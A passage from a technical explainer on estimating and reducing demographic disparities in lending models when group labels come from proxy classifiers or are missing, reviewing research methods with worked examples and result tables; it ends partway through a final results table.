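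A lender can use the labelled sample to check the two statements. In the example where the errors enlarged the gap, only the second holds. Among people labelled B, the model approved 26.7% of those actually in B and 20% of those actually in A. The estimates of the gap are 24.1 and 61.7 points, both above the true 20, so a lender that skipped the check would publish a range that excludes the true gap.

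Elzayn and colleagues tested their method on models that predict whether people vote in six southern US states, using 150,000 voters per state and the reported race of only 1,500 of them. The method's ranges for the disparity contained the true value, allowing for sampling error. They were on average 3.8 times narrower, and up to 5.5 times narrower, than those from Kallus and colleagues' method. The narrower ranges almost always showed which group the model favored. The wider ones did not, because they ran from about −50 to 50 points.

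### Three weak classifiers

Many of these corrections require error rates that the lender doesn't have. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable* argues that a lender can estimate them without labelling anyone, by comparing three attribute classifiers, and that the classifiers need not be accurate.

Suppose three classifiers each label every record A or B. The frequencies of the eight possible label patterns, such as A, A, B, add up to 1, so they provide seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are B's share of the records and each classifier's error rates in A and in B. If the classifiers make mistakes independently of one another within each group, and each does better than guessing, a lender can solve for all seven. It can do this separately for approved and rejected people, which allows error rates to differ between them. It then uses the error rates to recover each group's true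 approval rate.

The researchers tested this on COMPAS with three classifiers that predicted race from names with 68.85% average accuracy. Without correction, estimates of the demographic parity gap, whose true size was about 0.2, were off by 41 to 51%. Correcting with one set of error rates for everyone reduced the error to between 11 and 31%. Using separate rates for each decision did worse than the single set on every model, and no better than no correction on two of them. The researchers think the independence condition failed within the smaller sets of records for each decision.

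That condition is the weak point of the argument, because classifiers that rely on names will tend to mislabel the same people, such as Black people whose surnames are common among white people. If all three classifiers made exactly the same mistakes, they would always agree, and the method would estimate their error rates as zero.

The researchers recommend training the classifiers on different data sources and testing their labels for statistical independence. But any three useful classifiers will agree more often than they would by chance, because they all predict group membership. The test would therefore have to compare labels among people who share a true group, which again requires labelled records.

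They had more success with face photographs, where they created the independence by adding random errors to one classifier's labels and simulating the other two classifiers. When they flipped 40% of the labels, the first classifier was right only 58.45% of the time. The uncorrected estimate of the gap was off by 78%. Correcting it reduced the error to 9% with a single set of error rates and to 20% with separate ones. When they flipped far fewer labels, the classifier was 82% accurate, and correcting with a single set of error rates raised the error from 7% to 21%.

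The reason to prefer weak classifiers is privacy, since a label that is wrong 40% of the time reveals little about a person. The researchers calculate that flipping labels at this rate gives differential privacy for the group label with an epsilon of 0.41. But weak classifiers need much more data. If the lender's classifier were right for only 60% of each group, the shrinking factor would be 0.074 and the 20-point gap would appear as 1.5 points. Dividing by 0.074 restores the 20 points but also magnifies random error. With 10,000 records, the margin of error would be about 27 points either way, compared with 5 for the 90% classifier. The weaker classifier would therefore be practical for a platform with millions of users but not for the lender.

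### When to report a number, a range or nothing

A lender with a random labelled sample should report the gap in that sample, with its margin of error. A corrected proxy estimate may look more precise because it uses all 10,000 records, but it assumes the proxy's errors are unrelated to the decision, and a small sample can check this only roughly. Among 1,000 labelled records, about 90 will be people from A with a B label, so the lender will know their approval rate to within about 10 points. If that rate were 40% instead of 50%, the lender might not notice, and the corrected gap would be 32.5 points instead of 20. The lender can still use the proxy estimate as a cross-check, since a large difference from the sample gap is a sign that the errors and the decisions are related.

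Without labelled private records, a lender can justify reporting a single number only if the classifier is accurate enough that every gap in the possible range would lead to the same decision. The 99% classifier's range of 14 to 25 points might meet that test. Otherwise the lender should report the range, provided that it lies entirely on one side of zero or of the relevant threshold. A lender can report Elzayn and colleagues' narrower range if it has labelled a small sample and found that both of their conditions hold.

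If the range runs from −37.8 to 53.3, the lender should report that it could not measure the gap. It should not publish the 9.8 points its labels produce or say that it found no disparity, because readers would take either as evidence of a small disparity.

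## Fairness methods that can run on estimated groups

A lender that can't measure the gap between groups precisely can still try to narrow it. Reweighting, constraints during training and adjusted thresholds can all use estimated group labels instead of true ones. These methods differ in how sensitive they are to wrong labels, whether they can use group probabilities, and whether the lender has to estimate the group of every new applicant.

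### Reweighting and resampling

Suppose the lender uses the labels from its 90% accurate classifier to give the two groups equal weight. It labelled 1,800 records B and 8,200 A, so each B label gets a weight of 5,000/1,800 = 2.78 and each A label gets 5,000/8,200 = 0.61. By the labels, the groups are now balanced. By true group, they are not:

| Label | True group | Records | Weight of each | Total weight |
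|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 8,100 | 0.61 | 4,939 |
| A | B | 100 | 0.61 | 61 |
| B | A | 900 | 2.78 | 2,500 |
| B | B | 900 | 2.78 | 2,500 |

People who really belong to B get 25.6% of the total weight (2,561 of 10,000 units) instead of 50%. The 900 people from A with a B label count five times as much as they should, and the 100 people from B with an A label count about an eighth as much as they should.

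Proxy weights can change what the model learns. In an earlier example, one change to the model would prevent 90 errors in A and another would prevent 20 in B. With the correct weights, the change for B was worth 100 and the change for A was worth 50. With the proxy weights, an average person in B counts 2.56 times and an average person in A counts 0.83 times, so the change for B is worth 51 and the change for A is worth 74, and training would pick the change for A.

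Reweighting can use the estimated probabilities directly by giving each person a weight of 5 × P(B) + 0.556 × P(A), the same formula that describes an ideal dataset classifier's weights. In the example, this gives 2.78 and 0.61 again because the classifier produces only two different probabilities. A real classifier produces many, so the method can give a person with a 90% chance of belonging to B a higher weight (4.56) than a person with a 50% chance (2.78). With single labels, both would get the same weight.

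A lender that only wants weights could therefore use a dataset classifier instead, if the two datasets differ only in their mix of groups.

The lender could increase the weights further to make up for the errors, but this would also quickly add weight to the people from A mislabelled as B. To bring B's share to 40%, it would have to put 80% of all the weight on records labelled B. The 900 people from A with that label would then carry as much weight as all of B.

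Resampling copies or drops records instead of weighting them. If the lender kept all 1,800 records labelled B and a random 1,800 of those labelled A, B's share would again be 25.6%, but the lender would lose most of its data, including about 78 of the 100 people from B who were labelled A. If it has group probabilities instead of labels, it can draw each record with a chance proportional to its weight. Neither weighting nor resampling requires a new applicant's group.

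### Constraints during training

A constraint on proxy labels makes the model approve people labelled A and people labelled B at the same rate. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the model's decisions, this also equalizes approval rates between the true groups, because the measured gap is 0.488 times the true gap. A lender that tolerates a small gap has to allow for this shrinkage, since a limit of 5 points between the proxy groups permits a gap of about 10 points between the true groups.

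But training changes the decisions. Errors that were unrelated to the old model's decisions can be related to the new one's, for instance if the cheapest way to satisfy the constraint is to approve more people from A who have a B label. The counterexample in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* rules out a general guarantee, even when each label is the person's most probable group. Four neighborhoods of 100 people each are enough to show how this can happen:

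| Neighborhood | People in A | People in B | Most probable group | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | A | Approves everyone |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | A | Approves nobody |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | B | Approves everyone |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | B | Approves nobody |

The model approves exactly half of the people labelled A and half of those labelled B. But it approves 140 of the 200 people who are actually in A and only 60 of the 200 who are actually in B, a gap of 40 percentage points. More data or a better classifier wouldn't help, because the labels are already the best guesses possible from neighborhoods.

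Weighting people by their probabilities would reveal the gap, since the estimated approval rates would then be correct, at 70% and 30%. Most fairness software expects a single group for each record. To work with such software, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, enter every record twice, once in each group, and weight each copy by the probability of that group. The lender's 10,000 records become 20,000 rows. Someone with a B label appears as one A row and one B row, each with weight 0.5, and the weights of the B rows add up to 1,000, B's true size.

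### When probabilities are good enough

Diana and colleagues prove that the conditions for measuring a gap with group probabilities also apply to training. For demographic parity, constraining the model with the true probabilities is equivalent to constraining it with the true groups if the model uses only the features on which those probabilities are based. For error rates, the equivalence also requires that people with identical features have the same average outcome in both groups.

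Because the true probabilities are unknown, a weaker requirement is that the proxy be multiaccurate, meaning that its probabilities are right on average within each of a large collection of sets of people. For demographic parity, each set contains the people whom one candidate model would approve. In the last section's example, the approved people's probabilities of belonging to B added up to 410, but only 300 of them were members. A multiaccurate proxy avoids that error for any model the lender might train, although it may be badly wrong about individuals.

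If the error rate calculated from the proxy is within α of the true error rate for every candidate model and every group, then a model that equalizes the proxy error rates across groups also equalizes the true ones to within 2α.

Training such a proxy alternates between two steps. The first fits probabilities of group membership to the labelled reference records. The second searches the candidate models for one whose errors fall on people for whom those probabilities are wrong on average, and adds a penalty for that mistake. The steps repeat until the search finds no large mistake. If the fairness measure uses error rates, the search also needs outcomes in the reference records.

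The researchers tested this on census survey data from New York State, with six prediction tasks and three attributes: sex, race (white or not) and age (above or below 40). They trained each proxy and used it to train a model with a limit on the difference in error rates between groups. They varied this limit from 0 to 4.5 points. They compared four sources of group information: the true groups, single labels from logistic regression, probabilities from an ordinary linear regression, and multiaccurate probabilities.

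For predicting income, the results differed by attribute. With race, the multiaccurate proxy produced models with an overall error about 1 point higher and a gap about 0.3 points larger than the true groups did. Single labels did worst, and switching to the multiaccurate proxy improved accuracy by more than 1 point without widening the gap. With age, the multiaccurate proxy almost matched the true groups, while the other two proxies left a gap of at least about 1 point. With sex, single labels achieved the smallest gap of any proxy, but the models were clearly less accurate.

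On some of the other tasks the multiaccurate proxy failed, and the trained model exceeded its fairness limit. The researchers could detect each failure while training the proxy. Plain linear regression often did well, so a lender can reasonably start with ordinary calibrated probabilities and train for multiaccuracy only if those fail.

All of this assumes that the proxy's training data come from the same population as the private data. Diana and colleagues warn that a lender relying on a proxy may not notice if that stops being true, and they recommend proxies only when nobody can collect the real attribute.

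Once the lender has trained a constrained model, it doesn't need to estimate any new applicant's group, because training has already applied the constraint and the model uses only the ordinary features.

### Adjusted thresholds

A lender that sets a separate cut-off for each group needs a group label for every new applicant, and a wrong label affects that applicant directly. For example, someone from group B whom the classifier labels A faces the cut-off meant for A.

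When the lender's model approves 50% of A and 30% of B, and labelling errors are unrelated to its decisions, it approves 49.8% of the people labelled A and 40% of those labelled B. To equalize these rates, the lender lowers the cut-off for people labelled B until the model approves 176 more of them. If half of the 176 really belong to B, the true rates become 51.0% and 38.8%. The lender now measures no gap, but the true gap is still 12 points, down from 20. If all 176 belong to A, the true gap grows to 22 points.

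*Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2023) shows how to calculate the largest the true gap could be and how to choose thresholds that minimize that maximum. The method needs the attribute classifier's two kinds of error as shares of all records. At the lender, 9% of all records are people from A labeled B, and 1% are people from B labeled A.

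The bounds rest on the same idea as the ranges in the previous section, but the researchers apply it to true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose a larger company has the following figures:

- People who repaid and have an A label make up 25% of its customers, and so do people who repaid and have a B label.
- People from B with an A label make up 1% of customers.
- People from A with a B label make up 3% of customers.
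- The model approves 80% of the people who repaid under either label.

The company doesn't know how many of the labelling errors are among people who repaid, so in the worst case all of them are. The true-positive rate in B could then be up to 20.9 points higher than in A, or up to 11.3 points lower. The best correction lowers the rate for people labelled B to 75.6%, which leaves the measured rates unequal but makes the worst case 16.1 points in either direction. Equal measured rates are best only when the two kinds of error are equally common.

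This example also shows that the method can lower approvals for the group the company was trying to help, because it treats a gap in either direction as equally bad.

The correction uses four approval probabilities, one for each combination of label and original decision. A standard optimization program finds the four probabilities that minimize the worst case with the fewest wrong decisions.

Bharti and colleagues tested the correction on CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The model predicted whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and a separate classifier predicted the patient's sex with an error rate of 2.3%. Before the correction, they could certify that the true-positive rates of women and men differed by at most about 0.10. The correction lowered this bound to 0.06, with a small loss in accuracy. In a simulation where the group classifier made errors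 in only one direction, equalizing the measured rates increased the worst-case gap in false-positive rates.

They concede that equalizing the measured rates gave a smaller true gap on the X-rays than their method did. A company without true labels couldn't have known that, so it would have to choose between a better result on average and a better guarantee.

The lender can't use this method with its present classifier. The bounds require that the labelling errors be few compared with the approved and the rejected people under each label. But people from A with a B label make up 9% of all records, while people who repay and have a B label make up only 7.2%, so in the worst case none of those repayers would belong to B. For a model that approves 80% of the people who repay, the classifier would need to be right for about 99.3% of each group. The condition also failed in one of the researchers'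 tests, on health insurance data from California, because the insurance model's false-positive rate was too low, even though the classifier predicted sex very accurately.

### Shifting scores by probability

Thresholds tied to single labels waste what the lender knows about uncertainty. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* shows how to adjust a finished model with probabilities when the model predicts a number, such as a credit limit. For each person it calculates

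Δ = P(B | features) / (B's share) − P(A | features) / (A's share)

At the lender, someone with a B label has Δ = 0.5/0.1 − 0.5/0.9 = 4.44, and someone with an A label has Δ = −0.98. A person whose features give no information about their group has Δ = 0, and the method does not change that person's prediction.

The method pairs people who have positive values with people who have negative ones and moves the two predictions to a common value. The person with the larger Δ in absolute terms moves further. If the model predicted 40 for someone labelled B and 60 for the person paired with them, both would get

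(0.98 × 40 + 4.44 × 60) / (0.98 + 4.44) = 56.4

Because there is strong evidence that the first person might belong to B, moving that person's prediction closes more of the gap per unit of accuracy lost. The pairing is the set of matches that loses the least accuracy overall. The lender can also set a penalty that closes only part of the gap.

The researchers compared this method with the common shortcut of predicting each person's group and then applying the correction designed for known groups, using data on 20,649 law students and 1,994 US communities. Their method matched or beat the other methods that work without group labels, while the shortcut gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness. On simulated data, the shortcut barely changed the gap between the groups. The method handles only two groups so far, and it needs an estimate of every new person's probability of belonging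 to group B.

### How accurate the labels must be

The clearest comparison of the three approaches is in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025), which tests six methods on 7,214 criminal records from COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute, and on 30,000 credit card customers, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The researchers flipped group labels at random to produce 11 levels of accuracy from 0 to 100%, and also tried versions with more errors in one group than in the other. They applied each method with the flipped labels and measured fairness with the true ones, dividing the lower of the two groups' rates of positive decisions by the higher, so 1 is parity.

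Label accuracy hardly affected accuracy at the main task, but it did affect fairness. When label accuracy fell from 100% to 75%, adjusted thresholds and resampling lost the most fairness, and the disparate impact remover lost the least. The remover alters the features until they have similar distributions in both groups, so each label affects a decision only indirectly, but it needs a label for every new person. Above 90% label accuracy, adjusted thresholds gave the fairest decisions of the six methods. Between 70 and 80%, the methods were about equally fair, and at 75% all of them were fairer than a model with no correction.

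The researchers advise against using guessed labels that are less than 75% accurate. That threshold seems too low for two reasons. First, they created the errors by flipping labels at random, so the errors were unrelated to the decisions, but the North Carolina insurance data showed that real errors are often related to them. Second, the groups in these datasets are much closer in size than the lender's. A 75% accurate classifier would label 3,000 of the lender's records B, 750 of them correctly. Reweighting with those labels would raise B's share of the weight only from 10% to 14%.

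The same researchers also tested three real classifiers that guessed the sex of 736 politicians from their Twitter posts. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in the two groups) of 76.5%, and all three were more accurate for men. The main model, which predicted each politician's party, had a fairness ratio of 0.52 without correction. With guessed labels, the best method added constraints during training and raised the ratio to 0.73. With true labels, adjusting thresholds raised it to 0.94. Guessed labels therefore gave about half the improvement that true labels did, though the test set contained only about 150 people.

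### Leaving records out

If wrong labels do harm, the lender could use only the labels it trusts. Kenfack and colleagues tested this on five datasets. They kept the true groups for 20% of each dataset, trained an attribute classifier on that part, and used it to label the rest. They trained a model with a fairness constraint in several ways and averaged the results over seven runs. The next table gives accuracy and the demographic parity gap, both in percentage points, on census income data and on COMPAS.

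| Training | Census accuracy | Census gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 85.1 | 17.1 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| Constraint with true groups | 82.9 | 0.5 | 63.4 | 3.2 |
| Constraint with all predicted labels | 82.9 | 0.9 | 63.4 | 4.9 |
| Confident labels only | 83.0 | 0.7 | 67.6 | 8.5 |
| All labels, weighted by confidence | 84.6 | 3.2 | 67.2 | 2.7 |
| Random groups for uncertain records (CGL) | 83.4 | 0.9 | 61.2 | 3.2 |

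On the census data, leaving out the uncertain records made no real difference. The gap fell from 0.9 to 0.7, but each figure varied by about 0.5 from run to run. On COMPAS, leaving them out raised accuracy by 4 points but widened the gap from 4.9 to 8.5. Weighting by confidence did best on COMPAS, keeping almost all of that accuracy with a smaller gap than the constraint produced with true groups.

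Each of these results uses a single setting of the constraint. When the researchers varied its strength, models trained on confident labels generally gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than models trained on all the predicted labels. They argue that a model can hardly discriminate against people whose group it can't infer, so enforcing fairness on them reduces accuracy and does little to make the model fairer.

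A more extreme version of this idea trains on only the uncertain records, with no constraint. On the census data, this cut the gap from 8 points to 0.9, but accuracy fell from 82% to 77%. About three quarters of the people in that dataset have low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be nearly as accurate and have no gap. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether the method works.

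*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for leaving labels blank. Its method sorts the numbers in a neural network's internal representation of each record into two parts, one for making predictions and one for holding information about the group. A penalty keeps the first part as independent of the group as possible, and the network predicts from that part alone.

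They trained it on CelebA photographs to predict whether a person is labelled attractive, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Ordinary training gave a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points, and their method with complete gender labels reduced it to 18.3. With 30% of the labels missing, the gap was 28.0, so the method kept about 72% of the improvement. With 30% of the labels wrong, the improvement disappeared.

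The likely reason is that the penalty uses a measure of dependence that works like a squared covariance. If labels are missing at random, the sample is smaller but the dependence measured in it is still about right. Flipping 30% of the labels at random multiplies every covariance with gender by 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, so the squared measure falls to 16% of its true size. The penalty then responds only weakly to the dependence it is meant to reduce.

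So when the estimate of a record's group is close to 50/50, leaving the record unlabeled is usually better than guessing. The lender should still use that record to learn who repays and leave it out of the fairness constraint only. But the unlabeled records aren't a random sample. The 80% cut-off from the earlier example would leave no one labeled B, so the constraint would have nobody to compare with A. Leaving records unlabeled helps only if enough people from each group remain in the constraint. Kenfack and colleagues found that smaller groups can have more uncertain labels on average, though in their data those groups stayed reasonably well represented.

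### Guarding against a stated error rate

The lender can also give the training procedure the error rate of its group labels and require the gap between groups to stay small whichever labels are wrong. This is called robust optimization, and Diana and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal by Serena Wang and others to apply it to noisy group labels.

The lender first states the error rates it knows, for example that 900 of the 1,800 people labelled B belong to B, as do 100 of the 8,200 labelled A. Training then alternates between two steps. The program finds the largest gap among all assignments of people to true groups that fit those numbers, then adjusts the model to reduce that gap while keeping as much accuracy as it can. When training settles, no assignment consistent with the stated error rates gives a gap above the limit.

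The guarantee can be very expensive. Suppose the lender wants a true gap of at most 5 points in every case. With the 90% classifier, it would have to approve at most 50 of its 10,000 applicants or reject at most 50. If it goes on approving 48% of applicants, as it does now, these are the smallest gaps that it can guarantee:

| Classifier's accuracy in each group | Smallest guaranteed gap |
|---|---|
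| 90% | 53 points |
| 95% | 28 points |
| 99% | 6 points |

The true gap would usually be much smaller, because the worst case requires almost every error to push in the same direction. The lender can tighten the guarantee by ruling out the extreme assignments, for instance with a labelled sample that shows how errors relate to decisions. It can also give the program more detail, such as error rates for each income band.

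As with corrected gaps, the stated rates have to come from private records, or the guarantee may be false. Stating the upper end of their margin of error is safer.

### Choosing a method

Whichever method it picks, the lender should measure the gap in approval rates between groups on its 1,000 randomly chosen, labelled private records, before and after the correction. A gap measured with the same proxy labels that trained the model will look smaller than it is. The next table matches methods to label quality, with accuracy given for each group on private records.

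| What the lender knows about its labels | Suitable method | Must it estimate each new applicant's group? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99% accurate | Constraint that guards against the stated error rate | No |
| At least 99% accurate, and the model is already finished | Thresholds chosen for the worst case, if the condition on errors holds | Yes |
| Less accurate, but with calibrated probabilities based on all the model's features | Demographic parity constraint weighted by probability | No |
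| Confident for many people in each group and uncertain for the rest | Constraint on the confident labels, or on all labels weighted by confidence | No |
| About 90% accurate, with errors that may be related to decisions | Reweighting by probability, which will correct only part of the imbalance | No |
| About 75% accurate, with groups of similar size | Constraint during training, or the disparate impact remover | Only for the disparate impact remover |
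| Less accurate than that, or never checked on private records | A method that uses no group information | No |

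## Fairness methods that use no group information

If the lender's proxy labels are too inaccurate, or it has never checked them on private records, it can try to help the neglected group without identifying its members. Several methods give more weight in training to the records that a model handles badly, on the assumption that these include much of the neglected group. The goal is to maximize accuracy for the worst-served group. Researchers often trace this goal to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for maximizing the welfare of the worst-off.

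Suppose the lender's model predicts repayment wrongly for 900 of the 9,000 people in A (10%) and 300 of the 1,000 people in B (30%). The lender can see all 1,200 errors, but it can't see that a quarter of them are in B.

### Minimizing the worst possible loss

One approach, called CVaR (conditional value at risk), starts from a guess about the size of the smallest group, say 10% of the records, or 1,000. At each step of training, the lender finds the 1,000 records with the highest loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is) and adjusts the model to reduce their average loss. No group of at least 1,000 people can have a higher average loss than these records, so reducing their average lowers the upper limit on the loss of every such group, including B, whoever its members are.

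Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a smoother version of the same idea. They minimize

C × √(average of max(loss − η, 0)²) + η, with C = √(2 × (1/α − 1)² + 1)

where α is the smallest group's share of the records and η (eta) is a threshold that they find by search. A record with a loss below η has no influence on the model, and a record above it counts in proportion to how far above it is. With α at 10%, C is about 12.8.

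The ceiling can be far too high. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the lender's worst 1,000 records are all errors, so the ceiling is 100% even though B's true error rate is 30%. People in A account for three quarters of the errors. The ceiling is closest to a group's true loss when everyone in the group has a similar loss.

Hashimoto and colleagues were mainly worried about services that retrain on their own users' data. People who get poor results leave, so their group shrinks and the next model serves it even worse. To test this, they trained text autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Crowd workers typed tweets with the systems and rated them, and the researchers used the ratings to simulate users leaving over many rounds. Compared with ordinary training, the new method raised the median satisfaction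 of African-American English users from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for the other group.

They call the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be the group that has suffered discrimination.

### Training a second model to set the weights

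A rule that looks only at the size of the loss will select a record whose outcome someone entered wrongly just as readily as one from a neglected group. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, therefore give weight only to errors that follow a pattern. They train two models in alternation:

1. The main model learns to predict the outcome.
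2. A second model, the adversary, receives each record's features and outcome and produces a number f between 0 and 1. Training pushes f up wherever the main model's loss is high.
3. Each record gets a weight of 1 + f / (average f), so every record keeps some influence.
4. The main model trains on the weighted records, and the process repeats.

In the earlier example, 800 people from B and 1,800 from A live north of the river. If the model does badly there, the adversary might give northerners an f of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. The weights are then 3.9 and 1.3, and B's share of the total weight rises from 10% to 17% without any estimate of group membership.

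A linear adversary worked best on Lahoti and colleagues' datasets. Because it can't pick out individual records, randomly scattered mistakes affect it less than they affect a more flexible adversary, which can overfit to outliers. The linear adversary also can't help a group that is undetectable from the features and outcomes.

The lowest AUC of any group rose from 0.867 to 0.881 on census income data and from 0.790 to 0.798 on law school data, in both cases higher than with weights calculated from people's true groups. On COMPAS it fell from 0.674 to 0.658. The researchers suggest this is because race was harder to predict from the other COMPAS data (a linear model was right only 61% of the time, compared with at least 90% on the other two datasets) and because the COMPAS outcomes are known to contain errors.

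### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler procedure, which is to train a model briefly, list the training records it gets wrong, and then train a new model from scratch with each listed record repeated many times. The first training run must be short because a model trained for long enough can memorize the data and leave no errors to list.

If the lender repeats each of its 1,200 errors 20 times, B's share of the total weight rises to about 20%. More repetition cannot raise it above 25%, which is B's share of the errors and about what reweighting with the 90% accurate proxy labels achieved.

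Liu and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. Each group combines an attribute with an outcome, such as men with blond hair. The table gives the worst group's accuracy in percent. The last column gives results for training that uses every record's true group to minimize the worst group's loss.

| Task | Ordinary training | CVaR | Train twice | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds, where the background misleads | 72.6 | 75.9 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
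| Blond hair or not, in CelebA photographs | 47.2 | 64.4 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | 67.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| Whether an online comment is toxic | 57.4 | 60.5 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

The list of errors is a poor way to identify members of a particular group. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training photographs. The list contained 94.7% of those photographs, but they were only 9.4% of its records. On the bird photographs, though, replacing every listed record with a random one from the same group lowered the worst group's accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups on the list matters more than which records are on it.

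Keeping the list fixed also seems to matter. When the researchers made a new list after every 10 passes through the bird photographs, the worst group's accuracy was only 77.1%. CVaR changes its selection at every step, and on the same photographs the selection moved back and forth between groups.

### What these methods can and cannot target

Giving errors more weight does nothing to close a gap in approval rates if both groups have the same error rate. A model that is wrong about 20% of people in each group can still approve 50% of A and 38% of B, as in the first lending example. B has a tenth of the records and so a tenth of the errors. Repeating the errors therefore leaves the balance between the groups almost unchanged and does not push the model toward demographic parity.

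A model can also have equal error rates across groups and still violate equalized odds. If its mistakes in A are mostly approvals of people who default, and its mistakes in B are mostly rejections of people who would repay, the groups can have the same accuracy but very different true-positive rates. Defining groups by outcome as well as attribute partly limits this problem. The accuracy for blond men is then the true-positive rate for men, and if every group's accuracy is at least 81.1%, the true-positive rates of men and women can't differ by more than 18.9 points. But this limit is loose, and training isn't designed to close the remaining gap.

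Closing gaps between groups doesn't necessarily help the worst-off group. Lahoti and colleagues compared their method with one that uses true groups to reduce differences in false-positive rates. That method narrowed the differences, but on the census data its AUC for the worst-off group was 0.835, lower than with ordinary training.

Wrongly recorded outcomes do particular damage. Suppose the lender's data has wrong outcomes for 500 borrowers, in addition to the 1,200 errors above, and the first model disagrees with all 500. Repeating the errors 20 times raises those 500 records' share of the training weight from 5% to 24%. If loan officers wrongly recorded B borrowers as defaulters, the second model will learn the officers' bias more thoroughly than the first did. Wang and colleagues similarly point out in their survey that the "least advantaged group" such a method finds may consist mainly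 of misclassified records rather than a disadvantaged community.

Lahoti and colleagues tested this by flipping outcomes in the census data at random. They set Hashimoto and colleagues' method to protect any fifth of the data, and it did about as well as their own while fewer than 20% of the outcomes were wrong. Beyond that, Hashimoto and colleagues' method got much worse, while Lahoti and colleagues' method declined less.

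### Splitting records by confidence

Ni, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, suspect instead that a model's most confident predictions may be its most biased. They trained a simple model on COMPAS without race and compared its true and false positive and negative rates for Black and white defendants. For predictions with confidence below 60%, no rate differed by more than 13 percentage points. Above 80%, the gaps reached 35 to 37 points. They conclude that the model learned the bias in the recorded outcomes and reproduces it with high confidence.

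The Reckoner method splits the training records into low-confidence and high-confidence sets at a 60% threshold and starts one model on each. In each round, the low-confidence model trains briefly on the high-confidence model's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. The high-confidence model then takes a weighted average of the two models' parameters and trains on the recorded outcomes, while the low-confidence model returns to its starting point. A small extra network adds learned noise to the features, which is meant to discourage reliance on features the prediction doesn't need. The high-confidence model makes the final decisions.

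The table gives gaps in percentage points between groups defined by race, or by gender for CelebA. The equalized odds gap is the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

| Dataset | Measure | Worst-case loss | Adversarial weights | Reckoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Demographic parity gap | 25.3 | 25.4 | 20.7 |
| COMPAS | Equalized odds gap | 23.1 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| Newer census income data | Demographic parity gap | 12.2 | 13.1 | 9.8 |
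| Newer census income data | Equalized odds gap | 11.6 | 11.8 | 5.8 |
| CelebA | Demographic parity gap | 19.0 | 19.5 | 13.9 |
| CelebA | Equalized odds gap | 17.2 | 17.5 | 11.6 |

Accuracy was about the same for all three methods on the first two datasets, and slightly higher for Reckoner on CelebA. These comparisons favor Reckoner somewhat, since the other two methods aren't designed to reduce either gap, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't report results for ordinary training, so we can't tell how much of the original gap Reckoner removed. On the census data, a version without the confidence split was more accurate and had smaller gaps on both measures. Ni and colleagues think the split helps mainly when the recorded outcomes are biased. Even with the split, Reckoner left a large gap of 20.7 points on COMPAS.

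### Letting the method find its own groups

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, drop the idea of one model for everyone. They train a model that sorts people into a chosen number of groups, together with a separate prediction model for each group. They aim for two conditions:

- Each group's own model is at least as accurate for that group as a single model trained on everybody.
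- Each group's own model is at least as accurate for that group as any other group's model.

Without a further rule, the sorting model tended to put almost everyone in one group, so they add a penalty for unequal group sizes.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census income, two COMPAS tasks, German credit records and a bank's marketing calls. With two learned groups, it was more accurate than a single model on all five, by 0.6 points (violent reoffending) to 3.5 points (German credit). Training separate models by race, sex or age was less accurate than using a single model on at least four of the five. For 87% to 98% of the people in the test data, the assigned model did at least as well as every alternative. They split the data only into training and test sets and reported the settings that did best on each dataset, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

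The no-harm guarantee applies to the learned groups, so it can hold while B gets worse results. Suppose a learned group contains 4,400 people from A and 600 from B, and its new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 8% for A but raises it from 30% to 35% for B. The group's overall error rate falls from 12.4% to 11.2%, so the first condition holds.

### The group labels these methods still need

Each method has settings to choose, such as how long to train the first model and how often to repeat its errors. Liu and colleagues chose them by measuring the worst group's accuracy on held-out records (a validation set), all of which had group labels. When they chose the settings for average accuracy instead, the worst group's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on the bird photographs and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Ordinary training, which they had also tuned with group labels, had higher worst-group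 accuracy than this on both datasets, as the table above shows.

This dependence is still common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses group labels to select the final version of every method it compares. *ProME* (2026) does not use group labels in its main training, but it uses a labelled validation set to refit the model's last layer, tune it and choose the final version.

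Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, ran tests without any group labels. They chose settings based on accuracy for whichever outcome was predicted least accurately. For the lender, that would be the lower of its accuracies among people who repaid and people who defaulted. The table shows the accuracy of the worst group in percent. The last column shows their own method, MARLA.

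| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | Train twice | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients (GRACE) | 93.3 | 88.7 | 67.2 | 94.2 |
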